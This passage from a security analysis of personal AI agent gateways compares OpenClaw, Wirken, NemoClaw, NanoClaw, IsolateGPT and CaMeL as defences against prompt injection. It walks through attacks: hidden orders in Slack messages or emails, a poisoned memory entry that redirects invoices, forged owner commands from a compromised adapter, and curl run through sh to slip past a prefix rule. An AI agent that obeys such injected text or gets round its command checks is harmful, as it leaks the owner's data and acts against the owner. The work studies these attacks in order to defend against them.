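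Some gateways are also reachable directly from the internet. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a classification of AI agents, attributes this to Docker misconfiguration, cloud hosting and owners' deliberate choices. Counts of these gateways vary widely:

- On 31 January 2026, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 21,639 by searching for the title of the control page. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* puts the figure at around 1,000 less than a week earlier.
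- In February, the security company SecurityScorecard found more than 135,000, as Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reports.
- On 31 March, Censys data showed 63,070, according to a post on longform.social. This search identified the software from its responses and confirmed when each scan took place.
- Also in late March, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a live Censys check during a VentureBeat interview, which Claw Times reposted. It returned almost half a million, up from 230,000 a week before.

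The two late-March figures differ by a factor of about eight even though both come from Censys data, so the search terms probably explain much of the gap. The figure of 63,070 has a stated method, so it deserves more weight than a number read out in an interview. Because the methods differ, the four counts do not form a growth curve.

Censys found that most of the exposed gateways it saw still required a token, so they were not necessarily open to strangers. *ASTELD* cites more than 15,000 exposed gateways that attackers could exploit directly through known flaws, about 3% of the half million reported at the time. By default, OpenClaw now accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and it can be opened to other computers only if a working login is in place.

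The total number of advisories is an even weaker guide to risk. When OpenClaw's public list reached 647 in August 2026, Hermes Agent's was empty, although other organisations had published vulnerability records for Hermes. OpenClaw has received unusually close scrutiny, including a coordinated audit that produced 73 advisories in the project's first weeks under that name. The total does not show how many flaws remain unfixed or how many owners have installed the fixes. It also counts each flaw separately, but Suwansathit and colleagues found three, each rated moderate or high, that together let an attacker run code on the host without logging in. Prompt injection hardly appears in the total because the maintainers normally close such reports.

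### Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes a similar division in a service for business agents. The service separates the "brain", which is the model and the loop that calls it, from the "hands", which run its code. At first the loop, the session history and the code shared one container. If the container failed, the session was lost, and engineers could not easily debug the container because it often held users' data. It also held credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade the model to read its own environment to get them.

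Anthropic considered giving the agent weaker tokens, but that would mean guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with them. The concern is reasonable because the company's own practice has changed quickly. Anthropic says in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

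In the new design, the loop runs outside the sandbox and starts one only when the model needs it. For connected services, a proxy takes a token tied to the session, fetches the real credential from a vault and makes the request. A compromised loop could still misuse a service through the proxy, but it could not copy the credential, which it never receives. This design separates more than OpenClaw's basic division, in which the gateway both runs the agent and holds the credentials.

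Anthropic handles access to code repositories differently. When it sets up the sandbox, it uses the repository's token and connects that token to the local copy of git, so the agent can upload code without handling the token. The post does not explain where the token is stored afterwards, so it is unclear whether a malicious program in the sandbox could find it.

The separation also cut the median wait for the model's first output by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might never use. An owner with one gateway that is always running would probably gain less, since the old delay came from setting up a container for every session.

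On 12 November 2026, Anthropic opened a private beta that lets companies run the whole service themselves. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) notes that the credential protection covers only "supported API calls" and tools connected through MCP, a standard for linking agents to services. The customer is also responsible for updating the server and configuring the firewall correctly, much like an owner who runs OpenClaw.

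Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal agent, applies the idea to private accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), a separate service adds sign-in tokens to requests, and the browser runs in its own cloud virtual machine. The owner has no gateway to maintain, but a failure in Anthropic's credential service could affect many customers at once, whereas a break-in at a home gateway affects one household.

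OpenAI uses persistent agents internally, and *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists the elements of its approach as trusted control-plane services, sandboxing through Codex, automatic review, agent identity and monitoring. The control-plane services appear to do the job of OpenClaw's gateway. OpenAI also offers outside developers a similar separation through its Agents SDK, which keeps credentials outside the environment where model-written code runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026).

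OpenAI (2026) explains the automatic review in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Before Codex acts outside its sandbox, a second agent receives the planned action and the recent context. It can approve low-risk actions, or riskier ones that the user has sufficiently authorised, without interrupting anyone. But the reviewer has the same weakness as Hermes Agent's built-in checks, since an attacker may have influenced the text it reads.

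Codex's own sandbox restricts commands on the user's computer instead of moving them to a separate environment, so developers don't have to rebuild their tools in a container. The drawback, which OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges, is that commands can usually read files across the computer, including configuration files with API keys. The default profile blocks the network, so a command that reads a key cannot upload it directly.

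An attack can also escape the sandbox through files. In OpenAI's example, a command alters Prettier, a code-formatting tool installed in the project folder. The next time the user saves a file, the editor runs the altered tool outside the sandbox. An OpenClaw container that can write to a shared project folder creates the same risk. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend making the folder read-only unless it belongs to the agent.

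## Running each messaging channel as a separate process

An attacker who exploits an OpenClaw channel adapter gains control of the whole gateway, because the adapters run inside it. Wirken, an open-source gateway by security blogger Davi Ottenheimer, runs each adapter as a separate process. A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system normally stops other processes from reading or changing. Wirken runs shell commands in a container, as OpenClaw can, but runs the gateway and the agent directly on the host.

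Ottenheimer built it for companies whose security staff are accountable for what agents do, though it also runs on one person's computer. It supports nine channels, including Telegram, Slack, WhatsApp and Signal.

### One message through Wirken

Suppose the owner asks the agent over Telegram to add up a folder of invoices. The Telegram adapter has already proved its identity to the gateway. When the owner added the channel, Wirken created a pair of keys for that adapter using Ed25519, a digital signature method. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can only check them.

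In a challenge-response handshake, the gateway sends the adapter a fresh random value, the adapter signs it with its private key, and the gateway checks the signature using the public key it has on file. A program without the private key cannot produce a valid signature, and replaying an old one fails because each challenge is different.

gebruder's *Wirken*, the project's README, describes the rest of the path:

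1. The adapter asks Telegram's servers for new messages, then receives and decodes the owner's text.
2. It converts the text into a binary format called Cap'n Proto and passes it to the gateway through a Unix domain socket, a connection that exists only inside one computer. The gateway limits how much of each message it will process, so a small malformed message cannot keep it busy indefinitely.
3. The gateway scans the message for signs of prompt injection. It flags a suspicious message in its log but still delivers it.
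4. The gateway wakes the agent, which keeps nothing between turns, and rebuilds the conversation from a log. The agent then calls the model.
5. The model asks to run a command. Wirken checks whether the agent has permission, logs the action and runs the command in a temporary container without a network connection.
6. The reply goes back through the socket to the Telegram adapter, which sends it to the owner.

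If the agent crashes partway through a task, Wirken reports a failure instead of repeating the unfinished actions, so a crash does not cause the same email to be sent twice.

### What an exploited adapter can reach

In Failure B, an attacker exploits a bug in the Telegram adapter and runs code in its process. Wirken's adapters are written in Rust, which prevents most of the memory errors behind such attacks, but logic mistakes and flaws in outside libraries are still possible.

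The adapter can use the socket only to deliver incoming Telegram messages and collect outgoing ones. It cannot call a tool, read a Slack conversation or fetch another channel's credentials. The attacker can still read, change or withhold everything that passes through Telegram.

The attacker can probably copy the Telegram bot token too, because the adapter itself requests messages from Telegram and must include the token in every request. According to gebruder, only the gateway holds credentials. Ecosyste.ms' *Wirken* (2026), a copy of the README for version 1.6, describes each adapter as having its own set of tokens. These descriptions are consistent if the gateway stores all the credentials and passes each adapter only the ones for its channel. After an exploit, the owner should treat that channel's token as stolen.

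gebruder puts the blast radius of a compromised adapter at exactly one channel. That is a fair description of what the adapter can reach directly, but it leaves out what the attacker can get the agent to do. The gateway depends on the adapter to tell it who sent each Telegram message. An attacker can therefore write a message, label it with the owner's Telegram ID and deliver it as an ordinary order. The agent may then search Gmail or change code on GitHub for the attacker, who does not even need a prompt injection, since the model is supposed to obey its owner.

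Wirken's permission rules limit what these forged orders can do, because the agent has to ask the owner before taking some actions. But if the owner answers in the same Telegram chat, the attacker can forge the answers too.

### Earlier programs built this way

Security engineers have divided programs like this since at least the 1990s. Daniel J. Bernstein wrote the mail server qmail in response to Sendmail, which did most of its work in one large program with administrator rights. qmail split the work among small programs that ran under different user accounts and did not rely on one another to be secure. The program that received mail from strangers had no control over users' files.

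In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007), Bernstein later doubted that this had kept qmail secure. He gave more credit to writing fewer bugs and trusting less code, since restricting a program's rights does not remove its flaws. The argument also applies to Wirken, where a bug in the gateway code that reads messages from adapters may let an attacker cross the boundary.

OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, needed administrator rights to start a session for any user. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting its server into a small monitor that kept those rights and a separate process that handled the network connection with almost no rights. That process had to request each sensitive step, such as checking a password, from the monitor. About two-thirds of the code could then run without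 special rights. In June 2002, before publishing the details of a serious flaw, OpenSSH's maintainers urged administrators to turn on the separation because it would confine an attacker to the process with almost no rights.

Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, moved the code that interprets web pages into sandboxed processes that could not open the user's files. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson, Reis and the Google Chrome Team, 2008) estimated that this design would have contained about 70% of past browser flaws that let an attacker run code. The design protected the computer much better than the user's online accounts, because an exploited page process could still act on other websites where the user was logged in. In 2018, Chrome began running different websites in separate processes by default on desktop computers.

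In each of these programs, the code that read hostile input had few rights and could make only a few kinds of request to the rest of the system. The operating system enforced those limits with separate user accounts, an empty directory or a sandbox. Separate processes would not have been enough if they had all run with the same user's full rights.

Wirken may be weaker in this respect. Its README mentions no separate user account or sandbox for the adapters. The gateway starts them and can be installed as a service under the owner's account, so they probably run as the same user as the gateway. An attacker in an adapter could then try to read Wirken's files without using the socket. gebruder warns that shell commands pose the same problem if the owner turns off their sandbox, because they then run as Wirken's user and can read or rewrite files that its security depends on. Running each adapter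 under its own account, as qmail did with its programs, would block an adapter's direct access to Wirken's files.

The same weakness affects the log. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, and Wirken signs the result after every turn, so a deleted or altered entry normally shows up. But gebruder acknowledges that an attacker running as the same user could replace both the log and the public key that checks it. The owner would notice only by checking against a copy of the original key kept on another machine.

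### Claims that the documentation does not support

Ottenheimer has claimed more for Wirken than its code delivers. A comparison table in flyingpenguin's March 2026 post *Why I Replaced OpenClaw* describes cross-channel access as a compiler error. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare Agents Week* goes further and says of such access, "It does not build."

The idea is to give each channel's sessions a different Rust type, so that the compiler rejects any code that uses a Telegram session where it expects a Discord one. This check exists and has tests, but according to the project's READMEs, real messages didn't pass through it in version 1.6 and still don't in version 1.13.0. The channel's name is just text in each of those messages.

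The missing check matters less than the claim suggests. It would catch mistakes by Wirken's programmers, but it would not restrict an attacker already running code inside an adapter. Wirken's process boundary restricts that attacker. Still, anyone choosing a gateway from the March table would have thought Wirken had a guarantee it lacked.

It is also unclear how far the agent is separated from the credentials, because the README does not state whether the agent loop shares a process with the gateway. Its diagram shows the proxy for tool servers (programs that connect the agent to services such as Gmail) as a separate process, but shows the agent, the message router and access to the stored credentials together inside Wirken. The agent loop and the gateway therefore most likely share a process.

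The agent's code also connects directly to the model provider, so it has to use the owner's API key. gebruder writes that neither the agent nor the model ever sees credentials. That is true of the model, and of the tool-server credentials that the separate proxy handles, but the code that runs the agent probably does see the API key. A flaw in that code could expose the key and, if the messaging channels run in the same process, their credentials too.

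Some of Wirken's protections have improved. In version 1.6, if Docker was unavailable when the gateway started, Wirken logged a warning and ran the agent's commands directly on the host. Version 1.13.0 instead refuses to run them.

### Gateways with one process

Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway* describes a simpler arrangement for Hermes Agent, in which a single background process connects to every messaging platform, manages the conversations and runs scheduled jobs. If an attacker ran code inside one adapter, that code would share memory with all the others, so the attacker could use their tokens without forging a message.

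Hermes Agent does separate its adapters for reliability. If one keeps failing, the gateway pauses it and leaves the others running. This helps during a Discord outage, but it doesn't restrict an attacker's code. By default, the gateway also ignores people the owner hasn't approved. Anyone who gets through can usually ask the agent to use any of its tools, including a terminal, because nearly every platform gives it the full set.

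The benefit of separate processes can be written with the same kind of sum as before. Let pᵢ be the probability that an attacker exploits adapter i, ℓᵢ the loss from that channel, and Oᵢ the loss from everything else the gateway can reach:

One process: expected loss = Σ pᵢ × (ℓᵢ + Oᵢ)

Separate processes: expected loss = Σ pᵢ × (ℓᵢ + q × Oᵢ)

Here q is the share of the other losses that an attacker can still cause from inside the adapter, by forging orders or reading shared files. For the example owner's Telegram bot, Oᵢ includes Gmail, GitHub, Slack, WhatsApp and the laptop. Oᵢ is far larger than ℓᵢ, so almost all the benefit depends on q. It is close to 0 if each adapter has its own user account and the agent asks for confirmation outside that adapter before doing anything serious, but it could be close to 1 if the adapters share the gateway's user and the agent rarely asks. Nobody has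 measured q for Wirken.

Nous Research's *Hermes Relay (Connector)* describes an experimental alternative in which a separate service holds the bot tokens and communicates with the messaging platforms, and the Hermes gateway connects to that service over the internet. If the service runs on another machine, an attacker who exploits it does not gain access to the agent's computer, and one who takes over the gateway does not find the tokens there. But a single connector can serve several platforms and several customers, so one flaw in it could expose many tokens. Like a compromised Wirken adapter, a compromised connector could also forge messages from the owner. Nous Research recommends the ordinary adapters for people who run their own bots.

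### Ottenheimer's comparison with NemoClaw

In flyingpenguin's *Build an OpenClaw Free (Secure), Always-On Local AI Agent*, Ottenheimer works through NVIDIA's tutorial for NemoClaw, *Build a More Secure, Always-On Local AI Agent with OpenClaw*, and carries out the same steps in Wirken. NVIDIA announced the tutorial in April 2026. It uses Ollama, a program that runs AI models on the owner's computer.

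| Step | NVIDIA's tutorial | Wirken |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the local model | Opens Ollama to the network so that the sandbox can reach it | Keeps Ollama reachable only from the same computer |
| First Telegram message | The bot replies with a pairing code, and the owner approves it from inside the sandbox | No pairing |
| Opening the web page | Requires a secret token in the address | Requires no token, but accepts only local connections |
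| Running a command | Runs it in the same sandbox as the agent | Asks for approval where the rules require it, then uses a temporary container |
| Connecting to a new address | Blocks the connection until the owner approves it | Gives commands no network connection by default |

Ottenheimer argues that the awkward steps in the tutorial all come from putting one boundary around the whole agent. Wirken avoids them by leaving the agent on the host and putting smaller boundaries around the channels and commands. The comparison favors Wirken, as might be expected since Ottenheimer wrote both, but he also praises NVIDIA's engineering in it. In flyingpenguin's *Wirken 0.7.4 Agentic Switchboard Released*, Ottenheimer also accepts that more than one answer is reasonable.

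The criticism of local model access was correct. Ollama does not require a password, so once the owner has followed the tutorial, other devices on the home network may be able to use the model. NVIDIA has since changed NemoClaw's setup. According to NVIDIA's *Set Up Ollama*, Ollama now accepts connections only from its own computer, and on most systems a small proxy in front of it requires a token. OpenShell adds that token outside the sandbox, so the agent never receives it. If the set-up program finds Ollama open to the network, it restarts Ollama to accept only local connections. The tutorial still contains the old instruction, so anyone who follows it exactly may expose the model again. But the fix shows that a sandboxed agent does not need an unprotected model server.

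NVIDIA has the better argument on pairing. Strangers can find and message a Telegram bot, so the software needs a way to decide whose orders to follow. OpenClaw uses pairing codes for this. The owner can also list permitted users in advance, according to NVIDIA's *Set Up Telegram*. Ottenheimer writes that Wirken approves actions for each agent rather than approving each Telegram user, but that doesn't determine whose orders the agent follows. Wirken's README does not mention a check on who may message the bot, though Wirken may have one.

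NemoClaw's command for approving pairings runs inside the sandbox, where the agent's commands also run, so a hijacked agent might be able to approve an attacker's pairing code. Group chats are also open by default, so anyone in a Telegram group with the bot can give it an order by mentioning it.

The secret token gives NemoClaw's web page some protection that Wirken's lacks. Wirken's page relies on accepting only local connections and on checking which website a browser request comes from. Accepting only local connections did not protect OpenClaw's control page from its early-2026 flaw.

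Each design's network controls cover something the other's miss. Ottenheimer objects that NVIDIA's approach makes the owner judge connections because OpenClaw has no proper permission check on its tools. Wirken's check comes earlier and shows the owner the command itself. But NemoClaw's rules apply to every program in the sandbox, while Wirken's apply only to commands and a few built-in tools, which gebruder lists as a limitation. Wirken's tool servers and the part that calls the model open their own connections, which owners have to restrict with a firewall or something similar. Otherwise, a malicious tool server could send data to any address on the internet.

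The two designs also limit different kinds of damage. An attacker who exploits NemoClaw's Telegram adapter cannot copy its token but shares a sandbox with the agent and every other adapter. In Wirken, the attacker probably can copy the token but has a harder time reaching the other channels. If an attacker compromises the gateway or agent loop, NemoClaw still has a boundary between the attacker and the laptop, whereas in Wirken the attacker has the same access as the owner's user account. An owner could get much of both protections by running Wirken inside a virtual machine.

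The evidence for Wirken is thin. Ottenheimer publishes log extracts from version 0.7.5, in which Wirken refused an unapproved download command and the container blocked an attempt to write to its system directory. These show two controls working as intended in Ottenheimer's own use, not under attack. In early May 2026 the project had 118 stars on GitHub, and nobody appears to have published an independent security test of it. NVIDIA's *Run NemoClaw with a Local LLM* (2026) calls its own set-up a demonstration and tells users not to connect sensitive data or production accounts.

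### A hostile message through a working adapter

Separate processes do not protect against Failure A, in which the model follows an instruction hidden in something it reads. Suppose a colleague pastes a stranger's text into a Slack channel that the agent follows, and the text contains a hidden order to forward the owner's email. The Slack adapter decodes the message correctly, and the gateway's handshake confirms that it came from the genuine adapter, but not that the owner wants the agent to obey it. The model reads the order and can call the Gmail tool, even though neither the Slack adapter nor the gateway has a bug.

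Wirken has no email channel, so in the original Failure A the agent would fetch the hostile email through a tool server. The README's diagram shows the prompt-injection scan between the channels and the agent, so the scan would apparently miss a fetched email. Even when the scan detects an injection, it only flags it. gebruder relies on the permission rules and the command sandbox to limit a hijacked agent.

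Wirken sorts actions into three permission tiers. The agent can always search the web and use files in its own workspace. It needs approval the first time it runs a particular shell command or opens a file outside that workspace, and that approval lasts 30 days. Destructive actions, network requests and access to credentials need approval every time. According to Ottenheimer's comparison, so do commands beginning with any of sixteen high-risk prefixes. The README does not specify which tier covers sending an email through a tool server, the action that matters most in this attack.

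Judging a command by how it begins is also unreliable. In Ottenheimer's logs, Wirken refuses to run the download program curl, but then runs a longer command through the shell program sh because Ottenheimer had already approved sh. An injected instruction might therefore get around the curl rule by running curl through sh. The container has no network access by default, so the download would still fail, but an owner who gives a channel's commands network access weakens that protection.

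An approval applies to the whole agent, not just to the person or channel that prompted it. If one agent serves both Telegram and Slack, a hostile Slack message could trigger a command the owner approved in a Telegram conversation a week earlier, without the owner being asked again. Wirken can send each channel to a named agent, so the owner could in principle give Slack its own agent without the Gmail tool. The model might still try to follow an order hidden in a Slack message, but it couldn't open the mailbox.

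## Separating conversations, memory and tool access

A Slack agent without the Gmail tool can't open the owner's mailbox, but it can leave text where an agent with that tool will read it. Running each adapter in its own process doesn't prevent this, because the text reaches the second agent after the adapter has handled it.

Suppose a stranger posts in a Slack channel that the owner's accountant has a new email address, and gives one that the stranger controls. The agent saves the address to its memory. Two weeks later, the owner asks the agent on Telegram to send the October invoices to the accountant. The session that handles this request loads the address from memory and sends the invoices there from Gmail. A scan of incoming Telegram messages would find nothing wrong, because the request came from the owner and the hostile message had arrived earlier, through Slack.

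*Inside the lethal trifecta*, Ross McKerchar's guide for the security company Sophos, compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads in every session. The mildest injections end with the conversation they arrived in. Others persist in memory, and some spread to other agents through messages or shared storage. McKerchar advises logging every write to memory as a security event.

The tools that hostile text can use therefore depend on more than the session it arrives in. Let T(s) be the tools of session s. Let S(c) be all the sessions that text from channel c can reach, either directly or through something that one session writes and another reads. The tools within reach of that text are:

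T*(c) = ∪ T(s), over every s in S(c)

Removing the Gmail tool from the Slack session means that session can no longer use Gmail directly. It can still reach Gmail indirectly as long as a session with the Gmail tool reads the same memory.

In the agents that Niu and colleagues studied, memory files had no access control or check for tampering, and outgoing requests all used the same credentials, whatever text had prompted them. SeClaw, a hardened variant of OpenClaw, cut the overall success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly by removing features, but Gemini 3.1 Pro became more vulnerable to attacks on stored state.

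### What OpenClaw's sessions share

By default, direct messages from Telegram, WhatsApp, Slack and the web page join one continuous conversation, so the owner can start a task on a phone and finish it on a laptop. OpenClaw's *The main session* presents this as the right arrangement for an agent that only its owner talks to. Group chats have their own sessions, but the main session receives short notices about what happens in them. Before the software condenses a long conversation, the agent writes lasting facts into its daily notes, so a false fact can reach the notes without anyone asking the agent to remember it.

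An agent can also use its session tools to access other conversations. Under the defaults in OpenClaw's *Configuration*, an unsandboxed agent can list, read, search and message every session on the gateway, including those of other agents and other people. In an older copy of OpenClaw's documentation, the default limited an agent to its current session and any sessions it had started.

OpenClaw's *Multi-agent routing* says that the tool for reading another session's history does not mask secrets, so a password pasted into one chat can appear in another. OpenClaw labels messages sent between sessions as not coming from the user, but the label is only text in the model's input, so the model may disregard it.

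The owner can separate the agent's conversations at several levels:

| What to separate | OpenClaw's default | How to separate it | What still connects the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | One conversation for all direct messages, one for each group chat | Set `session.dmScope` to `per-channel-peer` | Session tools and memory files |
| Access to other sessions | Every session on the gateway | Set `tools.sessions.visibility` to `self` | Memory files, and shell commands that can open stored transcripts |
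| Memory files | One set per agent | Create a second agent | The Memory Wiki plugin, which keeps one store for all agents by default |
| Workspace | A starting folder, from which commands can open other folders | Turn on sandboxing | Any folder mounted in both sandboxes |
| Skills and tools | Agents share a common set of skills | List the skills each agent may use, and restrict the tools of sub-agents (helper sessions that an agent starts) | Any session with more tools that reads this one's text |
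| Agent | One agent for all channels | Route channels to different agents and turn off `tools.agentToAgent` | The gateway process |
| Gateway | One gateway | Run a second gateway under another operating-system user | Any account that both gateways can use |

OpenClaw's *Session management* recommends the `per-channel-peer` setting when several people can message the agent, since otherwise one person's private messages become visible to another. The setting gives each sender on each channel a separate history, but it does not restrict the session tools, so the agent can still fetch the other histories.

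For an owner with a single agent, `self` is the only visibility setting that confines the main session. Of the two values between `self` and `all`, `agent` lets a session reach every session of the same agent. The other, `tree`, normally limits a session to itself and the sessions it started, but OpenClaw lets the main session reach all of its agent's sessions. Even with `self`, an unsandboxed shell command could open the stored transcripts.

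Sandboxing also limits the session tools. A sandboxed session can reach only the sessions it started, but unsandboxed agents can still read its transcript. If the owner sandboxes the Slack session, a hijacked model there can't use the session tools to read the owner's secrets in the Telegram conversation. However, the main session can still read what the stranger wrote in Slack and act on it with Gmail. To prevent that, the owner has to keep untrusted text away from the session with the powerful tools.

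A second agent provides more separation, because each agent has its own workspace, memory, logins and history. But if the second agent's OAuth login expires or fails to renew, OpenClaw can use the matching login of the agent from which the second one inherits credentials. The list restricting which agents may contact one another can also stop working without warning. When the owner deletes an agent, OpenClaw removes it from the list, and if the list becomes empty, every agent can contact every other.

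Strict separation still requires separate gateways. OpenClaw's trust boundary is the whole gateway, so its maintainers do not treat the default access between sessions as a vulnerability. An owner who adds a public Slack channel to a personal gateway therefore has to change the settings themselves.

### NanoClaw's containers and agent groups

NanoClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs each active session in its own Docker container. It has about 29,300 lines of code, compared with 434,453 for OpenClaw, by the project's own count. A program on the host receives each message, writes it to the session's incoming database and wakes the container. The agent writes its reply to an outgoing database, and the host program delivers it. The channel adapters all run in that host program, so the containers do not separate them from one another.

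The container can access the session's folder, a shared workspace and some read-only program code, but not the owner's home directory. NanoClaw also makes the container's own configuration read-only, so a hijacked agent can't give itself access to more folders. By default, though, the container can connect to the open internet.

Each session belongs to an agent group, and all sessions in a group share a workspace, memory, settings and credentials. The agent can also run a command to retrieve transcripts of the group's other sessions, but the command blocks access to other groups' transcripts. According to NanoClaw's guide, separate sessions are "not a confidentiality boundary" within a group. The accountant attack would work between two containers in the same group because the Slack session could save the false address in a folder that the Telegram session also reads.

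The owner can let chats in an agent group share one conversation or give each chat or thread its own. Either way, the chats share the group's files, memory and credentials. Only separate agent groups keep these apart, and NanoClaw recommends separate groups for different people, levels of trust and jobs. If Slack and Telegram belong to unconnected groups, the false address never reaches the session that sends the invoices.

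NanoClaw also has a setting that stores group messages not addressed to the agent and shows them to it the next time it runs. This helps the agent follow the discussion, but it also lets anyone allowed in the discussion add text to the model's input. NanoClaw never stores messages from people its access rules block.

An agent can also keep separate memories for separate chats. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes a public beta assistant for shared workspaces that keeps a separate memory for each private channel. Public channels share one memory across the workspace, so a false fact planted in one public channel could still influence the assistant's work in another.

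### IsolateGPT

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, put the boundary around each application instead of each conversation. Their system has a central "hub" and a "spoke" for each application, and each spoke is a separate process with its own model and memory. To attach a file from a cloud drive to an email, it works as follows:

1. The user's request goes to the hub. A planning model there reads the request, earlier conversations and the descriptions of the available applications. It chooses the email application and notes that the cloud drive may have to help.
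2. The hub starts the email spoke and gives it the request, along with any stored data it needs and the user agrees to share.
3. The email spoke's model finds that it needs a file. It cannot contact the cloud drive itself, so it tells its operator, a piece of ordinary code, which asks the hub for the function it needs.
4. The hub replies with the permitted format for the request and the response. The operators drop any message that does not fit.
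5. The hub shows the request to the user, with a warning if it was not part of the original plan. If the user agrees, the hub passes it to the cloud-drive spoke.
6. The file comes back through the hub, again with the user's consent. The email application needs further consent before it sends anything.

Software can automatically check some kinds of data, such as dates and whole numbers. Free text is harder to check because correctly formatted text can still contain an instruction, so IsolateGPT asks the user to review it. The user can also grant a lasting permission for messages between two applications, but the system still asks before an irreversible action such as sending an email.

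Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with VanillaGPT, a version they built without isolation, and ran both on GPT-4. They used 1,598 attacks in which one application tried to control another, steal its data or steal data held by the system. Against VanillaGPT, 20.2% succeeded, and most of the rest failed because the model detected them. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as a request for the user's permission, and every request came with a warning.

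With or without isolation, the system got full marks on tasks that used one application or several, and scored 0.95 out of 1 on tasks where applications had to work together. Isolation added less than 30% performance overhead for 75.73% of the queries.

The attack test measured how often a permission request appeared, not how often a person would approve it. IsolateGPT also does not try to stop attacks within a single application, so a hostile email can still take over the email spoke and use it to do anything that doesn't require permission. Suspicious requests are harder to recognise with an always-on agent, because the hub checks each request against a plan based on what the user just asked. When an incoming email triggers the agent, the hub has only a standing instruction such as "deal with my mail", which almost any request could fit.

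The hub itself could be a weak point. It keeps a record of the user's dealings with every application, and its planner reads that record, so the design still has a shared memory. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists incomplete isolation of malicious information among six recurring flaws in defences against prompt injection. The paper's attack on that flaw led to the discovery of a previously unknown vulnerability in one framework. Its threat model assumes that an agent's memory is trustworthy, so it does not cover attacks like the one with the accountant's address.

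Some later research tries to reduce the overhead of isolation or make mistakes easier to undo. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that *DeltaBox* can save and restore an agent's state in a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed. Another design groups actions so that software can reverse them together, and it reversed every one in its developers' own tests. Restoring an earlier state could remove a false address from memory, but it couldn't recall invoices that had already been sent.

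### The Rule of Two and CaMeL

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two (2025), an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change something outside itself. McKerchar describes it as a generalisation of Willison's lethal trifecta, and it also covers harm other than theft, such as deleting mail.

The example owner's agent does all three. The owner could split it into a reader, which opens email but sends nothing, and a sender, which writes to people but never sees email. Each would obey the rule. But if they shared a memory file, the reader could save a false address and the sender could use it. The owner therefore has to apply the rule to all sessions connected by shared storage together, which is the difference between T(c) and T*(c). Even a reader that obeys the rule can mislead the owner with a false summary.

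McKerchar objects to limits of this kind, arguing that the most useful agents need all three abilities. CaMeL (2025), from Google DeepMind, permits the combination but controls individual actions. A model proposes an action, and a policy engine written in ordinary deterministic code outside the model allows or blocks it.

Such an engine needs the origin of each piece of data, which an ordinary agent can't provide. Once a model has read an email, that email may influence anything the model writes afterwards, including the recipient of a message. Willison's Dual LLM pattern avoids this by using two models. One plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools.

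That division lets software enforce a rule such as "text from email may not determine the recipient of a WhatsApp message". Suppose the owner writes, "Tell Maya when and where Jonas's dinner is."

1. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program to find Jonas's email, extract the date, time and place, look up Maya's number and send a message.
2. Ordinary code runs the program and gives every value a label that lists its sources. Maya's number has the label {owner, contacts}. The dinner's date and place have the label {owner, email}, since the request determined which email to open.
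3. When the program combines two values, the result keeps the labels of both: L(f(x, y)) = L(x) ∪ L(y).
4. Before the program sends anything, the policy engine checks the label of the recipient. It allows send(recipient, text) only if "email" is not in L(recipient).

Suppose Jonas's email contains a hidden instruction to send the details to another number. The reading model may be fooled into returning that number as the place of the dinner. The program then puts the number in the text of the message, which still goes to Maya. If a badly written program used the number as the recipient, the engine would refuse to send the message.

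The labels must also reflect decisions based on labelled data. For example, a program might write to Maya if the email mentions children and to her brother if it does not. Both numbers come from the owner's contacts, but the email's content determines which one the program uses. The engine therefore has to add the email's label to the recipient, or an attacker could influence who receives a message without supplying a number.

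Saved memories also need labels showing their source. If a false address for an accountant is saved with the label {Slack}, the label is still there when the agent reads the address two weeks later, and a similar rule could stop the agent from sending invoices there. A plain text file doesn't keep the label, so the agent can't tell the false address from one the owner typed.

Ji and colleagues group CaMeL with IsolateGPT and the newer designs ACE and FIDES, which all restructure the agent. The argument for this is that defences within the model keep failing. McKerchar cites tests of twelve such defences in which human attackers got past every one. He also writes that no production-grade version of CaMeL exists and that mainstream agents such as Claude Code and Hermes Agent have not adopted similar designs. For now, someone setting up a personal agent would have to build the labels and the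 policy engine themselves.

### An invitation by email and a message to a friend

A complete ban on moving text from email to WhatsApp would prevent the agent from telling Maya about the dinner. The owner has to permit one flow, from Jonas's email into the text of a message to Maya, but can keep the rule about recipients.

Permitting that flow lets whoever wrote the email send text to Maya under the owner's name. An attacker posing as Jonas could include a link to "confirm your seat", and Maya would be more likely to trust it because it came from a friend. If Maya has an agent that reads her messages, a hidden instruction could reach it too. If the reading model can see the whole mailbox, the owner's privacy is also at risk, because the hostile email might cause the model to give the contents of a different message as the place of the dinner.

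The model that reads an email should receive only that email. Software can then check the model's output by requiring a real date and time, limiting the place to a short line and rejecting links. These checks leave an attacker little room to pass on instructions or stolen text, but they do not detect a false address, because it has the same form as a true one.

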